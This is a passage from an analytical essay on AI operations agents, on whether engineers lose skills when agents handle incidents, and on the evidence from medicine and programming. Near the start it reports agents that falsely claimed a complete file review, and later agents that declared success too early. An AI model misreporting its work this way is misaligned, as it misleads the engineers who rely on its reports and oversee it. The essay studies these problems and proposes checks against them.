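But an agent that can read everything does not always do so. Smyth and colleagues set file reviews small enough to fit in each model's input, yet the agents opened every file in only about a third of runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to helpers increased coverage. The simplest safeguard is to count the files the agent opened, which requires no judgement. Zalando found that models overlooked details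 in the middle of long inputs, so its engineers split the analysis into several stages.

An agent is available at any hour and can join an outage without interrupting anyone. As an outage grows, responders need more help, but each newcomer takes up somebody's attention by asking what has already happened. SNAFUcatchers describe this as a dilemma for the people doing the repair. An agent can instead read the whole chat channel and the recent telemetry in a few minutes, though it will miss whatever people said aloud.

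The archive also stays searchable after the people who wrote it have left. Both its records and the memories of the engineers who stay go out of date as the system changes.

The last advantage, which may be the largest, is that an agent in another department can retrieve the original postmortem as soon as someone saves it. Lessons passed between people lose detail at every boundary they cross, from the team that had the outage to its department, then to the rest of the company and finally to the public. If all airlines had shared a store, TWA could have read United's warning before the 1974 crash near Dulles. Software companies could build such a store, but they tend to guard their postmortems like proprietary code, and agents don't change their reasons for doing so.

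A wrong lesson, such as the outdated line in Amazon's document, can spread just as quickly. Bad advice from an engineer spreads slowly, and a sceptical colleague may stop it. A company that shares lessons among all its agents therefore needs to test each lesson before releasing it and record where agents have used it, so that engineers can undo any damage.

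## Do the engineers still learn when an agent handles the incident?

Engineers probably learn less from an incident that an agent handles, but nobody seems to have measured this among the people who run large computer systems. Research in medicine and programming suggests that experts may lose skills they stop using and that newcomers may never acquire them. The evidence is stronger for the risk to newcomers.

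### The ironies of automation

The worry that automation erodes people's skills is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could, which left the operators with the hardest cases and without the easy ones that had kept them in practice.

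Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and that they recall this knowledge easily only if they use it often. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An engineer who takes over an outage that an agent could not fix has no time for this, and must also work out what the agent has already changed.

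In 1983, many operators of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later operators would not have. Companies that adopt operations agents now are in a similar position, because their senior engineers learned to handle incidents before the agents arrived. A few years of good incident response would therefore not show that newer engineers are learning those skills.

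Written procedures also cannot replace practice, because they never cover every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what the instructions leave out.

### What reliability engineers fear

Kalache applied this argument to operations agents in September 2026. He argues that engineers safely develop an intuition for their systems by handling routine incidents, so the better agents get at handling these, the less prepared engineers will be for the rest. He predicts that the average time to resolution will fall, but that complex incidents will take much longer to resolve.

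The average incident could easily get shorter while the hard ones get longer. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a year that take 40 minutes each and five hard ones that take four hours each. If an agent cuts the routine ones to ten minutes and the hard ones grow to six hours, the average falls from 50 minutes to about 28, and total downtime falls by almost half. The company might therefore be better off even if Kalache is right. It would be worse off only if long outages cost much more per minute than short ones, which they often do.

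In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, Elizabeth (2026) asks where engineers will develop their intuition if they see only novel outages. She worries that they will stop reading raw logs and forming their own hypotheses, and that newcomers will never learn to. Nash (2024), who runs the VOID incident database, criticised the assumption that automation in software simply replaces people.

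These are mostly arguments and analogies. Elizabeth's evidence comes from medicine and aviation. Kalache also relies on aviation, describing TransAsia Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. But airline pilots already train regularly in simulators, so the crash also shows that training can fail. Both writers work for companies that sell tools to operations teams, and Kalache's employer helped develop the incident simulation he recommends.

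The argument depends on agents still needing people, and for now they do. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), the best model completed 65 per cent of 20 realistic operations tasks. Some attempts failed because the agent's repair did not last or because it declared success too early. If agents come to handle nearly every incident, engineers will have even less practice, but companies will also need their skills less often.

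### Evidence from endoscopy

The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and turned it on or off depending on the date.

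The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The AI may not have caused it, however. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients may have differed in other ways and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also seem to have been busier, so they may have been more hurried. The number of examinations analysed, with or without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards.

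*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
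| Inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

After adjustment, the first and last phases did not differ significantly. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31 per cent. The Norwegian results make a fall of more than about a quarter unlikely for either group.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish results are more relevant to operations, because an on-call engineer also works alone only occasionally, while the agent handles the rest.

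The Norwegian trial is less reassuring about inexperienced doctors. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they might have improved more in that time without AI. But in a retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later did better in the colonoscopies they performed themselves. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI's effects on doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is.

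### Evidence from programming

The evidence on learning is better because researchers assigned AI help at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

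The engineers who used AI scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the part of programming most like diagnosing an outage. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

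How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, four people who relied on the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable engineers may have been the ones who asked only about concepts.

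Schoolchildren showed a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand mathematics students, in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This evidence is weaker because people who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask for help.

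None of these studies followed engineers through years of outages. The Trio quiz came minutes after the tasks and tested a new skill, whereas most on-call engineers already know how to debug. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that they use a debugger less and break problems into parts less often when they work with AI, but the survey did not measure their ability.

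An engineer's knowledge could also become outdated faster than a doctor's, because a large computer system changes every week while human anatomy stays the same. This happens even if the engineer forgets nothing. Building the system helps engineers keep up with the changes. The on-call engineers D'Antonio and Xie studied at Amazon Web Services, for example, also developed the service. But engineers will learn less this way if coding agents write most of the software.

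### When the agent writes the postmortem

Engineers can also learn from an incident by writing about it afterwards. Le, Pieper and McGarvey describe writing a postmortem as "an essential learning process" in *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (2024). They built a tool to help draft postmortems at the monitoring company Datadog, and wanted it to save effort while leaving engineers in control.

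Suppose an agent at the online shop restarts the programs and the database timeouts stop for an hour. An engineer who writes the postmortem from scratch has to explain why the connections ran out, and may notice that the restart didn't reveal the cause. If the engineer is given a finished draft instead, they only have to decide whether it sounds right, and Palcuie found that Claude's drafts sounded convincing even when they were shallow.

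In a post on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein criticises AI-written incident reports but welcomes AI that does the tedious work of gathering data for them. The post starts from a joke by Reginald Braithwaite about a product that writes incident reports for other AI to read. The joke describes a real risk, because if the same agent handles the incident, drafts the postmortem and later retrieves it, its first explanation can become the company's record without an independent check. If that explanation is wrong, the agent may repeat and reinforce the error, as agents did in experiments with stored runs.

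Companies that sell drafting tools reply that engineers can spend the time they save on discussion. Rootly (2026), Kalache's employer, says AI drafts free a team to apply critical thinking in the review. The claim is marketing, but it fits the evidence from debriefs, which supports structured discussion and doesn't cover writing alone. A company that spends the saved hours on a longer meeting might lose very little learning, but having a finished document also makes the meeting easier to cancel.

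A sensible division of work is for the agent to assemble the timeline and for an engineer to write the explanation before seeing the agent's. A company could test this by randomly choosing which minor incidents get an AI draft and, a month later, asking the engineers involved to diagnose a variation of the same fault.

### How agents might help engineers learn

Engineers may not learn much from routine incidents. An engineer who fixes a full disk for the first time learns where the system keeps its logs, but by the tenth time mostly just loses sleep. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents for network operations, reports that far fewer incidents needed human attention, so engineers could concentrate on novel failures and on improving the system. The playbooks it describes also recorded knowledge that only senior engineers had held.

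Such playbooks preserve knowledge for the agent, but engineers who never use them will not learn much from them. The time they gain for improvements may be worth more than that learning. Hochstein argues in *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that engineers who understand how components interact can help more with difficult incidents. Engineers could build that understanding by studying a few incidents closely, or by checking patterns that an agent finds across thousands of postmortems, as Zalando's engineers did.

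It is unknown whether they would use the time this way. D'Antonio and Xie studied an agent that suggested runbook improvements, but they tracked only the runbooks and tickets, not what the eight engineers learned.

Agents could also train newcomers on old incidents. An agent could show the original alert and telemetry, withhold the cause, and answer questions as the newcomer investigates. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a similar idea with 54 people learning to solve programming problems. They learned most when the AI came with a scenario and a workbench where they could run and debug code. They learned less from an AI teacher that also withheld complete solutions but had no workbench.

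### Drills and other remedies

Bainbridge's remedies were to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, to give them practice on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault. Bainbridge therefore thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

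Airlines give their pilots regular simulator practice. US captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, which covers emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Rootly and Uptime Labs have built a similar exercise for software engineers, who respond to a simulated outage at an online shop while language models play the chief executive and customer support. Kalache thinks engineers need this practice too, because watching an agent or reading its explanation cannot replace it. The Trio results make Kalache's view plausible, but they do not show that drills shorten real outages.

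Reserving some real incidents for people is the closest match to Bainbridge's hands-on periods. The team that D'Antonio and Xie studied had 29 tickets per engineer over 17 weeks. If an agent resolved nine in ten of those, each engineer would handle about three. Giving one in ten of the agent's tickets back to people would raise that to between five and six. Customers would wait longer for some repairs, so the company should reserve incidents that do little damage.

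In a less demanding version, the agent investigates at the same time as the engineer but hides its answer until the engineer has written down a hypothesis. The engineer gets practice and immediate feedback, and the agent can step in if the outage gets worse. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with a similar division of work, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Diagnosing an outage is a very different skill, so the benefit might be much smaller.

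*Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes building teaching into coding agents so that developers keep learning while the agents work. Teams can also hold review meetings about incidents an agent solved. The debrief studies support this only indirectly, because their participants discussed work they had done themselves. Such a meeting would be closer to a debrief if the engineers first tried to diagnose the incident from the original telemetry, before seeing the agent's findings.

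All of this takes time that the company may have bought the agent to save. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.
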